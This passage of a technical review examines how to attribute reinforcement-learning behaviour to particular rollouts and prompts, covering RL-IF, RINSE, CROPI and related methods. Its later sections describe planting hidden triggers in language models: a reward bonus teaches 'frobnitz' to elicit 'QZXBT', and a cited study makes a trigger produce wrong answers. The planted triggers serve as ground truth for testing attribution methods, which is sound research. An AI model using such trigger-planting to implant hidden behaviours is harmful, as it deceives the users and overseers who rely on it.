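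Liu and colleagues also tested the scores directly by removing individual records and retraining with the other rollouts held fixed. The gradient-tracing scores correlated highly with the measured effect after one round, but not over longer horizons. The target was again the return surrogate.

If filtering raises the return, that doesn't show that the top-ranked records caused a specific behavior, such as the car slowing down. Hu and colleagues used the action target only to describe training, and used a return target in all their removal experiments. They acknowledge that their framework lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation. When Nautiyal planted a behavior with known causes, gradient scores did not reliably identify the rollouts responsible.

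A fairer test of the action target would take little computing. It would remove the records with the highest scores for slowing down, retrain for that one round from the same policy, and compare the probability of slowing down with the probability after removing the same number of random records. The random records should match the high-scoring ones in action and sign of advantage, because otherwise the scores could pass merely by picking records in which the car slowed down and was rewarded for it.

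## How is influence followed across later rounds?

A record can keep affecting a policy long after the round in which it was used for training. Liu and colleagues, who developed RL-IF, show this in LunarLander, a task in which a simulated craft must land gently. They removed single records from a training run and measured the effect on the return surrogate over increasing numbers of rounds. Two of the records looked harmful at first, because removing them improved the surrogate, but after more rounds the policy did worse without them.

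Two selected records show only that such reversals happen. But Liu and colleagues also found a systematic error in one-round scores, which tend to overrate records from late in an episode. The scores that Hu and colleagues use for filtering can't correct for this, because they measure influence only up to the end of the round.

### Removing one occurrence

RL-IF estimates the leave-one-out effect $f(\theta_T^{-z})-f(\theta_T)$, which Liu and colleagues call RL-LOO. This is the change in the target $f$ when one occurrence $z$ of a record is left out of its minibatch and the altered policy collects its own data from then on. The target is the negative of the return surrogate, computed on rollouts from the final policy, so a negative RL-LOO means that the final policy would have been better without $z$. If the advantages are exact and the removal changes the policy only slightly, RL-LOO is approximately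 the drop in expected return from removing $z$.

In supervised training, *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) estimates the effect of removing an example from a single epoch while keeping the order of the batches unchanged. It adds up these estimates to approximate the effect of removing the example from every epoch. An analyst could extend this idea to a rollout record by adding up the estimates for each of its occurrences, as long as their effects are small enough to add.

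### Carrying a push forward

Let $\theta_t^{(0)}$ be the policy that collects the buffer for round $t$, and $\theta_t^{(j)}$ the parameters after the $j$-th gradient step on that buffer. Each step subtracts $\eta_t/b$ times the sum of the loss gradients in a minibatch of $b$ records. Suppose $z$ is in the minibatch at step $l$ of round $k$. Give it weight $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1, and let $\Delta$ be the derivative of the parameters with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$. Right after that step,

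$$\Delta_k^{(l)}=\frac{\eta_k}{b}\,\nabla\ell(\theta_k^{(l-1)},z),$$

which is the push that $z$ gave the parameters, with its sign reversed.

The other steps in round $k$ use records that the policy has already collected. Each step starts from slightly different parameters, so its gradients differ slightly too. Differentiating the update gives

$$\Delta_k^{(j)}=A_k^{(j)}\Delta_k^{(j-1)},\qquad A_t^{(j)}=I-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_x\nabla^2\ell(\theta_t^{(j-1)},x),$$

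where the sum runs over the minibatch. This is the optimization effect, and unrolled differentiation uses the same matrix in supervised training. In the four-number example, the step size and the Hessian were both 1, so the matrix was zero and each step erased the push before it.

From round $k+1$ on, the change also affects which records the policy collects. If $P_t(x\mid\theta)$ is the probability that policy $\theta$ produces record $x$, the average gradient in round $t$ is $\sum_x P_t(x\mid\theta_t^{(0)})\,\nabla\ell(x)$. The derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so this average can be differentiated using only samples from the current policy. The result is a second matrix,

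$$B_t^{(j)}=-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_x\nabla\ell(\theta_t^{(j-1)},x)\,\nabla\log P_t(x\mid\theta_t^{(0)})^\top,$$

and the full recursion for later rounds is

$$\Delta_t^{(j)}=B_t^{(j)}\Delta_t^{(0)}+A_t^{(j)}\Delta_t^{(j-1)}.$$

The term with $B$ is the sampling effect. The product $\nabla\log P_t(x)\cdot\Delta_t^{(0)}$ estimates the relative change in how often the policy produces $x$. If removing $z$ makes a later record 10% more likely, $B$ adds 10% of that record's contribution to the update.

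At the end of training, the score is $\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top\Delta_T$. Computing $\Delta$ separately for every record would take far too long, so Liu and colleagues run the recursion backward. They start from $\nabla f(\theta_T)$, multiply by the transposed matrices from the last step to the first, and take a dot product with each record's gradient along the way. One backward pass scores every occurrence without storing $A$ or $B$ as a matrix. However, it needs the parameters at every gradient step, which limits it to short stretches of training.

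In practice, $B$ covers only part of the sampling effect. The probability of a state-action record includes the probability of reaching that state, but Liu and colleagues use only the gradient of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The estimator therefore cannot distinguish a policy change that leads to different states from one that changes the actions chosen in the same states. The approximation is exact if the record is a whole response to a fixed prompt.

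The derivation also ignores that the PPO loss depends on the policy that collected the buffer, through the denominator of $\rho$. The version of PPO used here replaces clipping with a KL penalty because clipping makes the loss non-smooth. This penalty also depends on the collecting policy. Finally, the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, although several experiments use Adam. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) identifies that mismatch as the largest configuration error in supervised attribution.

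### What the theorem says about sampling

Liu and colleagues call the estimator with both effects RL-IF-full and the one without $B$ RL-IF-opt. They prove a theorem about the difference. Let $\bar A_t$ be the product of the optimization matrices in round $t$, and $\bar C_t$ the corresponding matrix with sampling included. After $H$ further rounds,

$$\Big\|\prod_t\bar C_t-\prod_t\bar A_t\Big\|\le\big(e^\alpha H^\alpha-1\big)\prod_t\|\bar A_t\|,\qquad\alpha=\frac{G\sqrt L\,\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2}.$$

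Here $G$ bounds the size of the loss gradients, $\Lambda$ bounds the Hessian, and $L$ bounds the average squared size of $\nabla\log P_t$. With $M$ gradient steps per round, the learning rate must be $\eta_0/M$ in the first round after the removal, half that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. The theorem also requires $\eta_0\Lambda<1$.

The bound is tight only if $\alpha$ is small. Over five rounds, $\alpha=0.01$ limits the difference to 2.6% of the product on the right, but $\alpha=1$ allows it to be more than twelve times that product. The theorem doesn't show that $\alpha$ is small in any actual run. A small $\eta_0\Lambda$ doesn't guarantee a small $\alpha$, because $\alpha$ also grows with $G$ and $L$.

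If the learning rate stays constant instead of shrinking, the same proof gives a bound that grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

At least one of the experiments violates the theorem's assumptions. On Ant, where a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk, Liu and colleagues measured a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 2,400. They used a learning rate of 0.0001 and made 20 passes over each buffer, so a round has at least 20 gradient steps. That makes $\eta_0$ at least 0.002 and $\eta_0\Lambda$ at least 4.8, but the theorem requires $\eta_0\Lambda$ to be less than 1.

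Even when the assumptions hold, the bound applies to the largest possible effect over all directions in parameter space. Later training might nearly erase a particular record's direct effect on the parameters, and most of its remaining influence could then come through sampling.

### Comparing the scores with retraining

To test the estimator, Liu and colleagues trained policies on Ant and on HalfCheetah, another simulated walking task, for two consecutive rounds. They drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples, the number one round collects in these tasks. They removed each subset, retrained 32 times with newly collected rollouts and averaged the results. On FrozenLake, they instead removed single occurrences and used 256 retraining runs, again over two rounds with new rollouts.

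| Scores | Ant, LDS | HalfCheetah, LDS | FrozenLake, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 | −0.063 | not reported |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 | 0.538 |
| RL-IF-opt | 0.191 | 0.218 | 0.461 |
| RL-IF-full | 0.192 | 0.218 | 0.687 |

On Ant and HalfCheetah, Liu and colleagues find that following the push through later steps clearly helps, but adding the sampling term makes almost no difference.

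The table supports only the narrower conclusion that the estimated sampling term barely changes the ranking. Both versions leave most of the variation unexplained, and a larger sampling effect could account for some of it. A direct check would be to remove the same records and retrain twice, once on the recorded later rollouts and once on new ones. The difference between the two results would give the sampling effect without an estimator. With only two rounds, the removal can also change only one later buffer.

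An LDS of about 0.2 is low compared with the best results in supervised training. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B when 1% of the data is removed. It fixes the data order and all other randomness, so every change in the model comes from the removal. In reinforcement learning, each new set of rollouts adds variation that no attribution method can predict, and averaging 32 runs reduces this noise but does not eliminate it. Removing as many samples as a whole round collects is also a large change for a first-order estimate.

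Influence estimates can become inaccurate over long horizons even without resampling. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to small language models learning arithmetic from a fixed dataset. Within 100-step windows, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, many scores overflowed, and with clipping to prevent this, the LDS was only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs. An incorrect score for a distant round may therefore have a cause other than the missing sampling effect.

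On FrozenLake, the sampling term raised RL-IF's correlation from 0.461 to 0.687, although the lower figure has a standard error of 0.16. Without the term, RL-IF did no better than TracIn.

Liu and colleagues explain the difference between tasks with a ratio, the learning rate times $\sqrt L$ divided by $\Lambda$. It is about 18,000 times as large on FrozenLake as on Ant, because FrozenLake has much lower curvature and a learning rate 50 times as high. The ratio fits the three tasks, but it doesn't come from the theorem. Higher curvature lowers the ratio, which suggests a smaller sampling effect, but it loosens the theorem's bound on that effect.

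### Filtering several rounds at once

RINSE, the filtering method built on RL-IF, works on a window of up to five rounds:

1. Train normally and save the rollouts. End the window early if the average return falls.
2. Score every record in the window with RL-IF-opt, using the policy at the end of the window for the target.
3. Discard a fixed share of the records, starting with those whose removal should help most.
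4. Go back to the policy at the start of the window and retrain on the remaining records.

Liu and colleagues compared RINSE with ordinary PPO and with IIF, the one-round filter, on six control tasks. They report that RINSE needed 42.8% fewer rollouts on average than PPO to reach the same performance, though the six figures in their main table average 44%. The corresponding average for IIF is 32%. They chose the share of data to discard based on what worked best for IIF, so the comparison does not favor their own method. RINSE also reached the highest return on every task. On Ant, its best return was 1,643, compared with 862 for IIF and 734 for PPO.

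The time savings are smaller because scoring and retraining make each round 62% to 128% longer. RINSE was faster than PPO on four tasks but took 3% longer on Ant and 16% longer on FrozenLake.

Looking further ahead helped on Ant and HalfCheetah, but the benefit leveled off at a window of four or five rounds, and the longest windows sometimes did slightly worse. Without the rule for ending a window early, progress on Ant and BipedalWalker was slow and erratic, so some of RINSE's large gains on those tasks depend on that rule as well as on the scores.

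RINSE scores records without the sampling term and retrains on the recorded rollouts instead of collecting new ones. Its success shows that the optimization effect over several rounds is useful for choosing data, but it gives no evidence about the sampling effect.

Liu and colleagues also used RINSE to make GPT-Neo 2.7B less toxic. They set the window to two rounds, discarded 10% of the samples and replaced the Hessian with an approximation that is faster to compute. Each training step took about 1.5 times as long as a standard one, but overall RINSE reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as IIF. They measured toxicity on prompts from a different dataset with a different classifier, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to exploit the reward model. At the same level of toxicity, its text was at least as fluent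 and varied as text from the model trained without filtering.

### When a success is rare

In all of these tasks except FrozenLake, nearly every rollout gives the policy something to learn from. A hard math problem with a right-or-wrong reward is different. If the policy solves it with probability $p$, a GRPO group of $G$ responses produces a learning signal only if it contains both a success and a failure. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives the probability of this as

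$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G.$$

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) found that the formula predicted the share of wasted groups almost perfectly at each step of a simulated GRPO run on 6,000 prompts.

Suppose $p$ is 1% and each group has four responses. Only 3.9% of groups then carry any signal. If the policy finds a correct solution and one update on it raises $p$ to 5%, that share rises to 18.5%. This gain comes entirely through later sampling, so a replay with fixed rollouts would not capture it.

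The sampling term in RL-IF would often miss it too. This term sums over recorded rollouts, each multiplied by its loss gradient. At $p=5\%$, more than 80% of groups contain only failures, so their advantages are zero and they contribute to $B$ only through the KL penalty. If the recorded run has only such groups for this prompt, RL-IF-full and RL-IF-opt give nearly the same score, and sampling appears not to matter.

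When a later success is in the record, the first-order estimate can instead be far too large. Suppose the log-odds of success depend linearly on one parameter, and removing the first success lowers $p$ from 5% to 1%, a fall of 80%. Extrapolating from the slope at 5% predicts a fall of 157%, which is impossible.

The example only illustrates how the sampling effect could dominate, and its jump from 1% to 5% is an assumption. Liu and colleagues write that the sampling effect need not be small in general, and that it is an open question when it dominates.

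Training runs sometimes depend on rare successes. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming puzzles that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. They first rewarded partly correct programs, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of the model's programs were complete solutions, before the rate climbed suddenly to nearly 100%. They did not measure the influence of individual rollouts, but in a run like this, an early success could matter mainly through the successes it leads to. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) had already linked plateaus in reinforcement learning to the way an agent's learning controls its future data.

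Reruns can differ noticeably because of random sampling alone. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) continued training from one checkpoint in two ways that differed only in the random sampling of rollouts. Of 134 benchmark problems that the checkpoint had failed, one continuation newly solved 12 and the other 8.3, averaged over three runs. An experiment that removes one rollout has to distinguish the effect of the removal from this kind of random variation.

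The choice of task also affects whether sampling seems important. In *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) added a similar sampling term for agents that learn how to adapt to new tasks, so that early exploration would get credit for later rewards. They considered HalfCheetah a weak benchmark because even a linear policy can solve it, and built a grid world where the agent has to discover the rules by exploring. The sampling term sped up learning in the grid world, but final performance was similar without it.

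Including the sampling term can add a lot of variance to the estimate. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (Vuorio, Beck and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of derivative to tune learning rates for a simple choice between rewards. The tuning drifted away from the best setting without the sampling term and converged with it. But the full estimate had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than the simplest estimate, which omitted the term and also looked only one step ahead. The variance of the sampling term also grows with the number of samples in each update, because every sample helps determine the next policy. A larger buffer therefore doesn't necessarily make the estimated sampling effect more reliable.

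## How is a prompt's influence estimated without generating new responses?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answers, the prompts stay fixed while the policy's responses change throughout training, so an analyst can score each prompt much like a supervised training example. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang et al., 2025) does this with gradient tracing and uses the scores to choose training problems.

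Let $J(x)$ be the policy's expected reward on prompt $x$. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this is the probability $p$ that the policy solves $x$. A small training step on $x$ changes the solve rate on a test question $x'$ in proportion to

$$\nabla J(x)\cdot\nabla J(x'),\qquad \nabla J(x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Each gradient is an average over responses that the current policy would write. Two identities that Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GradAlign*, use in a proof give a more intuitive form:

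$$\nabla J(x)=p(1-p)\Big(\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta\mid\text{correct}\big]-\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta\mid\text{wrong}\big]\Big).$$

A prompt therefore helps on a test question if the gradient that separates the prompt's right answers from its wrong ones also separates right from wrong answers to the test question. Yang and colleagues prove that, ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO's advantage changes only the length of this gradient in expectation. The proof requires binary rewards, and they give a counterexample with three reward levels.

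### The cost of new responses

The average over responses takes the most time to compute because the responses have to be generated. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, batches of 128 and responses of up to 8,192 tokens, a rollout step took 319.8 seconds on average, while a forward and backward pass took 35.9 seconds. Generation is slow because the hardware has to read the model's weights again for every new token, while a training pass processes a whole stored response at once.

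An analyst also has to score every candidate, including those training will never use. The pool in this study had 47,000 problems, but a training phase of 200 steps used only 25,600 prompts, counting repeats. Generating new responses for the whole pool before each phase would take longer than generating responses for the phase itself.

### Reusing the starting model's responses

Zhu and colleagues sample responses to every problem once, from the starting model $\pi_0$, and reuse them for the rest of the run. In principle, reweighting can correct for the fact that a different policy wrote them:

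$$\nabla J(x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

However, the ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 500 tokens has become 2% more likely, the response gets a weight of about 20,000, and a few responses dominate the average.

The remedy comes from TRPO, the predecessor of PPO. The current policy's expected reward equals the starting model's expected reward plus the average of the starting model's advantages over the states and tokens that the current policy visits. TRPO approximates this by keeping the states that the starting model visited and reweighting only the choice of the next token. With $K$ stored responses, the gradient estimate becomes

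$$\hat g(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{1}{|y_k|}\sum_t\rho_{k,t}\,\hat A_k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{k,t}\mid s_{k,t}),\qquad\rho_{k,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{k,t}\mid s_{k,t})}{\pi_0(y_{k,t}\mid s_{k,t})}.$$

This is GRPO's gradient without clipping or the KL penalty, and its denominator uses the starting model instead of the policy that collected the latest batch. Computing it takes only one forward and backward pass over stored text.

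At the start of training, every ratio is 1 and no correction is needed. Later, the ratio adjusts for the next token but not for the text before it. If the policy learns to check its answers by substituting them back into the equation, but no stored response does this, reweighting can't add it. The advantages also become outdated, because they reflect how well the starting model did. Yang and colleagues also raise the first objection, and add that the estimate gets noisier as the two policies diverge.

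Zhu and colleagues argue that the policies stay close because the KL divergence during training usually remained below 0.1. If that is a per-token average, as training software often reports, the policies could still differ a lot over a response of several hundred tokens.

### How accurate is the estimate?

Zhu and colleagues checked the estimate at step 200, using 50 problems that both the starting model and the current policy solved in some but not all of eight attempts. For 40 of the 50, the cosine between the reused-response gradient and the on-policy gradient exceeded 0.6. But when they used each set of gradients to list the 10% of problems most similar to each problem, the lists shared only 28.8% of their entries, compared with roughly 10% expected by chance.

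If all the gradients share a large common component, the cosines can be high even when the rankings are poor. Comparing each reused-response gradient with the on-policy gradients of *other* problems would show whether they share one, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. It also doesn't repeat the check at steps 400, 600 or 800, when the stored responses are older.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from noise in the on-policy gradients. Yang and colleagues computed gradient similarities twice from independently sampled responses. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, and 0.79 with 512. Eight new responses would therefore also give an unreliable ranking.

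### A projection that works better with less

Zhu and colleagues trained the full model instead of adapters, so the gradients cover all 1.5 billion parameters. They shorten each gradient by keeping a random subset of its coordinates and applying an ordinary random projection to that subset.

A test on another set of 50 gradients measured how many of each gradient's nearest neighbors, the 10% with the highest cosine similarity to it, remained so after projection. Projecting the full gradient preserved about 13% of them, hardly better than chance, while projecting only a random tenth of the coordinates preserved nearly 80%. The pattern was the same for a three-billion-parameter model.

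Discarding coordinates can't help in exact arithmetic, so the problem must come from the computation. Zhu and colleagues suspect rounding errors, since they used 16-bit numbers, which have about three significant digits. In that format, 2,048 plus 0.9 is still 2,048, and a sum over a billion terms can lose many small ones. Repeating the projection with 32-bit numbers would be a simple test. In the training runs, they kept 1% of the coordinates.

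### From dot products to cosines

Each gradient is scaled to length 1 before the comparison, which turns the dot product into a cosine. This keeps response length and solve rate from strongly affecting the scores. But the dot product of the unscaled gradients predicts the improvement from a training step. Compared against a gradient of length 1, a prompt with gradient length 10 and cosine 0.2 has a dot product of 2, while one with gradient length 1 and cosine 0.6 has a dot product of 0.6. The cosine ranks the second prompt higher, although a step on the first would help more than three times as much.

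Ignoring vector length can still be the better choice when the lengths are mostly noise. When Yang and colleagues replaced the rewards on half their problems with coin flips, cosines separated the intact problems from the corrupted ones more clearly than dot products did.

Cosines computed from stored responses can also rank a problem near the top when the policy has nothing left to learn from it. If the starting model solved the problem half the time and the policy now always solves it, the stored responses still give a gradient with a definite direction. In one analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the current policy's average solve rate on the 100 top-ranked problems rose from 75% at the start of training to 87% late in training. At 87%, at least a third of groups of eight responses contain only correct answers and produce no learning signal.

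### CROPI

The full method, CROPI, repeats the selection at the start of each phase. It scores and ranks every problem for each validation set, adds up the reciprocals of each problem's ranks, and trains with GRPO on the 10% of problems with the highest sums. This favors problems that rank very high for one validation set over those that rank fairly high for several. For example, a problem ranked first for one validation set and 10,000th for another scores 1.0001, while a problem ranked third for both scores 0.67.

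The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in percent. The targeted tests are GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the validation questions. The untargeted tests are four other mathematics benchmarks.

| Training problems | Targeted, step 500 | Targeted, step 1,000 | Untargeted, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.2 | 64.2 | 25.7 |
| All 47,000 | 68.0 | 69.4 | 27.1 |
| Random 10%, redrawn each phase | 67.3 | 68.0 | not reported |
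| 10% with solve rates nearest one half, chosen once | 68.3 | 69.1 | 26.5 |
| 10% with both right and wrong answers, chosen once | 68.4 | 69.3 | 27.9 |
| 10% with highest influence, chosen once | 68.6 | 68.7 | 26.3 |
| CROPI | 69.5 | 70.3 | 29.6 |

Selecting prompts by influence only once did worse than training on all the data, so most of the benefit depends on updating the influence scores as the policy changes.

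CROPI had an advantage over methods that use only solve rates because its validation questions came from the test sets (20% of each, up to 100 questions). Zhu and colleagues excluded these questions from the reported scores, but CROPI still chose training problems using examples of the kind of question on which the model would be tested. By step 800, 99 of the 100 top-ranked problems for GSM8K came from GSM8K's own training set, up from 71 at the start. A baseline that chose the problems whose wording was most similar to the validation questions would show how much the gradients add. The gain on untargeted tests suggests that CROPI did more than match the test format, although there was no such gain at step 500, when CROPI scored 26.4% and full-data training scored 27.0%.

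On the seven-billion-parameter model, CROPI reached 58.6% on targeted tests after 600 steps, compared with 57.4% for full-data training. Most of that difference comes from AIME24, a competition set where CROPI led by one question out of the 24 left after the validation questions were removed. On untargeted tests, the gain was larger, 59.7% against 56.7%. On a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, CROPI gained 0.8 points on targeted tests and nothing on untargeted ones.

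In the headline result from Zhu and colleagues, full-data training needed 2.66 times as many steps as CROPI to reach 70% targeted accuracy on the first 1.5B model. Counting selection time reduces the speedup to about 2.2 times in wall-clock time, since each phase took 1.2 hours of selection and 5.2 hours of training on eight H100 processors. Full-data training never got above 70.2% in 2,000 steps, and near a plateau, a small difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in training time. When both methods had run for the same time, CROPI led by 0.9 points at 12 and 18 hours and by 0.6 at 24.

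The selection time also excludes the initial sampling, which ordinary GRPO doesn't need. If they stored eight responses per problem, as in training, the initial sampling generated as many responses as 367 training steps.

### Prompts that can never score

A prompt's estimated gradient is zero if the starting model's stored responses are all right or all wrong. Only about 19,000 of the 47,000 problems had both right and wrong responses for the 1.5B model, and 18,000 for the 7B model. CROPI's top 10% of the pool was therefore about the top quarter of the problems it could score.

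A score of zero is usually reasonable for a problem that the starting model always solves. But if the model never solved a problem, the stored failures give a score of zero even though the policy may learn to solve it later. The model may also have failed every time by chance. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight responses will be failures. A zero score for a problem with only failures reflects uninformative data and isn't evidence that the prompt had no influence.

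Zhu and colleagues suggest adding correct solutions from a stronger source or reusing responses collected during training. Yang and colleagues instead generate new responses every ten steps, so a problem can enter the ranking once the policy starts to solve it. They estimate that this adds 65% more computation, but they train on 128 responses per problem. With eight responses per problem, the same scoring would take about ten times as much computation as the training updates.

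### Selection without gradients

Several 2026 methods choose prompts using the model's internal state or token probabilities, and don't need gradients or correct answers. They give a prompt the same score whatever the developer wants to improve, so they can help with selection but can't trace a particular ability to particular prompts.

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection*, generate one response per prompt and measure how far the model's hidden state moves between the beginning and end of the response. Their method, SHIFT, favors prompts that produce large movements and differ from those already chosen. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 62.7% on held-out MATH-500 questions after training on seven problems selected this way, compared with 53.7% for random selections. They also checked the scores directly by training on single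 prompts, which the work on CROPI did not do. The five highest-scoring prompts raised accuracy by 12.6 to 17.7 points, and the five lowest-scoring by 2.3 to 12.0. Testing only the two extremes makes the relationship between score and accuracy gain look stronger than it would across the whole pool.

Later experiments found little or no advantage for SHIFT over random selection. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (Jiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the seven-problem experiment with four training seeds, and random selection scored 64.0% on MATH-500 against 63.9% for SHIFT. The paper also introduced LIFT, which measures how much the question raises the probability of the first part of the model's response. SHIFT took 3.7 to 9.1 times as much compute to select prompts as LIFT did. Across six combinations of model, dataset and budget,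 SHIFT's average accuracy was at most 0.7 points above random selection's, and LIFT's was at most 1.3 points above.

*CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses no responses. It runs the model once on the prompt and measures the activity of 46 attention heads that seem important for reasoning. On a 7B model, training on the 10% of problems with the least activity beat random selection by 1.6 to 2.9 points on three benchmarks, but scored 1.6 points lower on AIME. The useful direction (low or high activity) was different for a 1.5B model, and selecting by activity made no detectable difference on a pool of olympiad problems.

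None of these three papers compares its method with CROPI, and *RISED* (2026) excludes CROPI because CROPI uses validation data. The best evidence on how far to trust small gains comes from *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight other ways of selecting or reweighting responses with 12 seeds each. GRPO raised average accuracy by 7.8 points, but none of the eight methods reliably beat uniform sampling. One selection method led after three seeds but fell below uniform sampling after all 12. CROPI's targeted gain of 0.8 points at step 1,000 is small enough to need testing across many seeds too, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between seeds.

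## How can one tell whether an attribution in reinforcement learning is right?

Researchers rarely know which rollouts a policy learned a behavior from, so they usually judge an attribution by indirect evidence. The table ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked rollouts look relevant | The attribution is worth testing | Whether those rollouts changed the policy |
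| Training improves after filtering | The discarded rollouts were worse on average than the rest | Which rollouts caused a specific behavior |
| The method finds a planted cause | It can find causes of that kind | Whether it can find natural causes |
| Retraining without the named rollouts changes the behavior more than retraining without random ones | The named rollouts contributed to the behavior | Whether other rollouts contributed too |

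### Relevant examples and better training

A training example can resemble a behavior without having caused it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions. In a tenth of the examples, a trigger appeared in a particular context and the answer was wrong. Another tenth contained the same trigger in other contexts, with correct answers. Ranking examples by similarity of internal representations selected these harmless examples twice as often as chance. But when they removed 500 of the harmless examples and retrained the model, the trigger still produced the wrong answer 81% of the time, the same as before.

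Better training is weak evidence that an attribution is right, because Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when their rewards are random. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that rewarding incorrect answers also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B or made it worse.

A higher score after filtering therefore doesn't show that the filter chose the right rollouts. The obvious control is to filter rollouts at random, but the main comparison in *Learning from the Right Rollouts* doesn't include it. Testing on a newer benchmark also helps, because the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025.

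### A planted trigger word

Researchers can check an attribution against a cause they planted themselves. In BehaviorTrace, Nautiyal's open test kit for attribution in reinforcement learning, the model Qwen2.5-1.5B had to learn to say the nonsense word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained "frobnitz". A supervised warm-up on ten examples introduced the association. GRPO training followed for 1,000 steps, with four prompts per step and four responses to each prompt.

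During the first 200 steps, a random half of the responses received a large bonus if they contained QZXBT. The responses that received it, about 1,500 of the run's 16,000, are the answer key. Nautiyal repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

To check whether these responses taught the behavior, Nautiyal removed them and retrained, in a closely matched earlier setup where the bonus lasted for the whole run. The share of 20 test prompts that produced QZXBT fell by 0.350, 0.150 and 0.300 on the three seeds. Removing an equal number of other rollouts, chosen at random, did not change the share on any seed. On the first seed, the model still produced the word on about 65% of the prompts after the rewarded rollouts were removed, because of the warm-up.

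This is good evidence that the bonus mattered, although the smallest drop was only three prompts and the runs predate Nautiyal's checks for errors such as accidentally resuming an old run. The experiment validates the planted cause but does not validate the attribution methods, because it removed the known answers instead of the rollouts that a method had ranked highest.

### Finding the steps but not the rollouts

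In the first test, each method ranked all the rollouts. Its score is the fraction of its top k rollouts that are in the answer key, where k is the number of rollouts in the key. The last row gives the expected score for picking rollouts at random from the first 200 steps.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
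| TracIn over checkpoints | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Random | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.081 |
| Random, first 200 steps only | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |

The three targeted methods scored more than four times chance, but so did gradient size, which uses no information about the behavior. Gradient size scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat all three on two of the seeds. Someone who knew only when the bonus applied could have done better than any of these methods.

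This is because GRPO gives updates of similar scale to all groups whose rewards differ within the group, and no update to groups whose rewards are all equal. The bonus created differences in reward, so steps with large gradients mostly came from the bonus period.

Within that period, every method scored within 0.03 of chance. All 16 rollouts in a step shared one recorded gradient and therefore one score, so even a perfect ranking of the steps would have reached only 0.55 to 0.58.

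Separate gradients would not fully solve the problem. Nearly half the responses in the bonus period received the bonus, and only half were eligible, so roughly nine in ten responses must have contained QZXBT. The rewarded and unrewarded responses had similar text and differed mainly in their rewards, so a method has to use the advantages to tell them apart.

### Verdicts that change with the sample

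Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response. The training logs held only hashes of the text, so this test used new responses generated from each run's checkpoint at step 100. It measured whether a method ranked responses containing QZXBT above other responses to the same prompt. This is easier than identifying which rollouts taught the behavior, and searching the text for QZXBT would do it perfectly.

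Fluency, the average log-probability that the model assigns to a response's tokens, did at least as well as every gradient method. On seed 2, its AUC was 0.724, compared with 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for the better of two methods that use gradient direction. By step 100, 82% to 93% of responses contained QZXBT, so responses without it tended to have a low probability under the model.

Nautiyal next adjusted for fluency and used a cleaner target, the difference between the gradients of two sentences identical except for the trigger word. The table shows the resulting AUCs.

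| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

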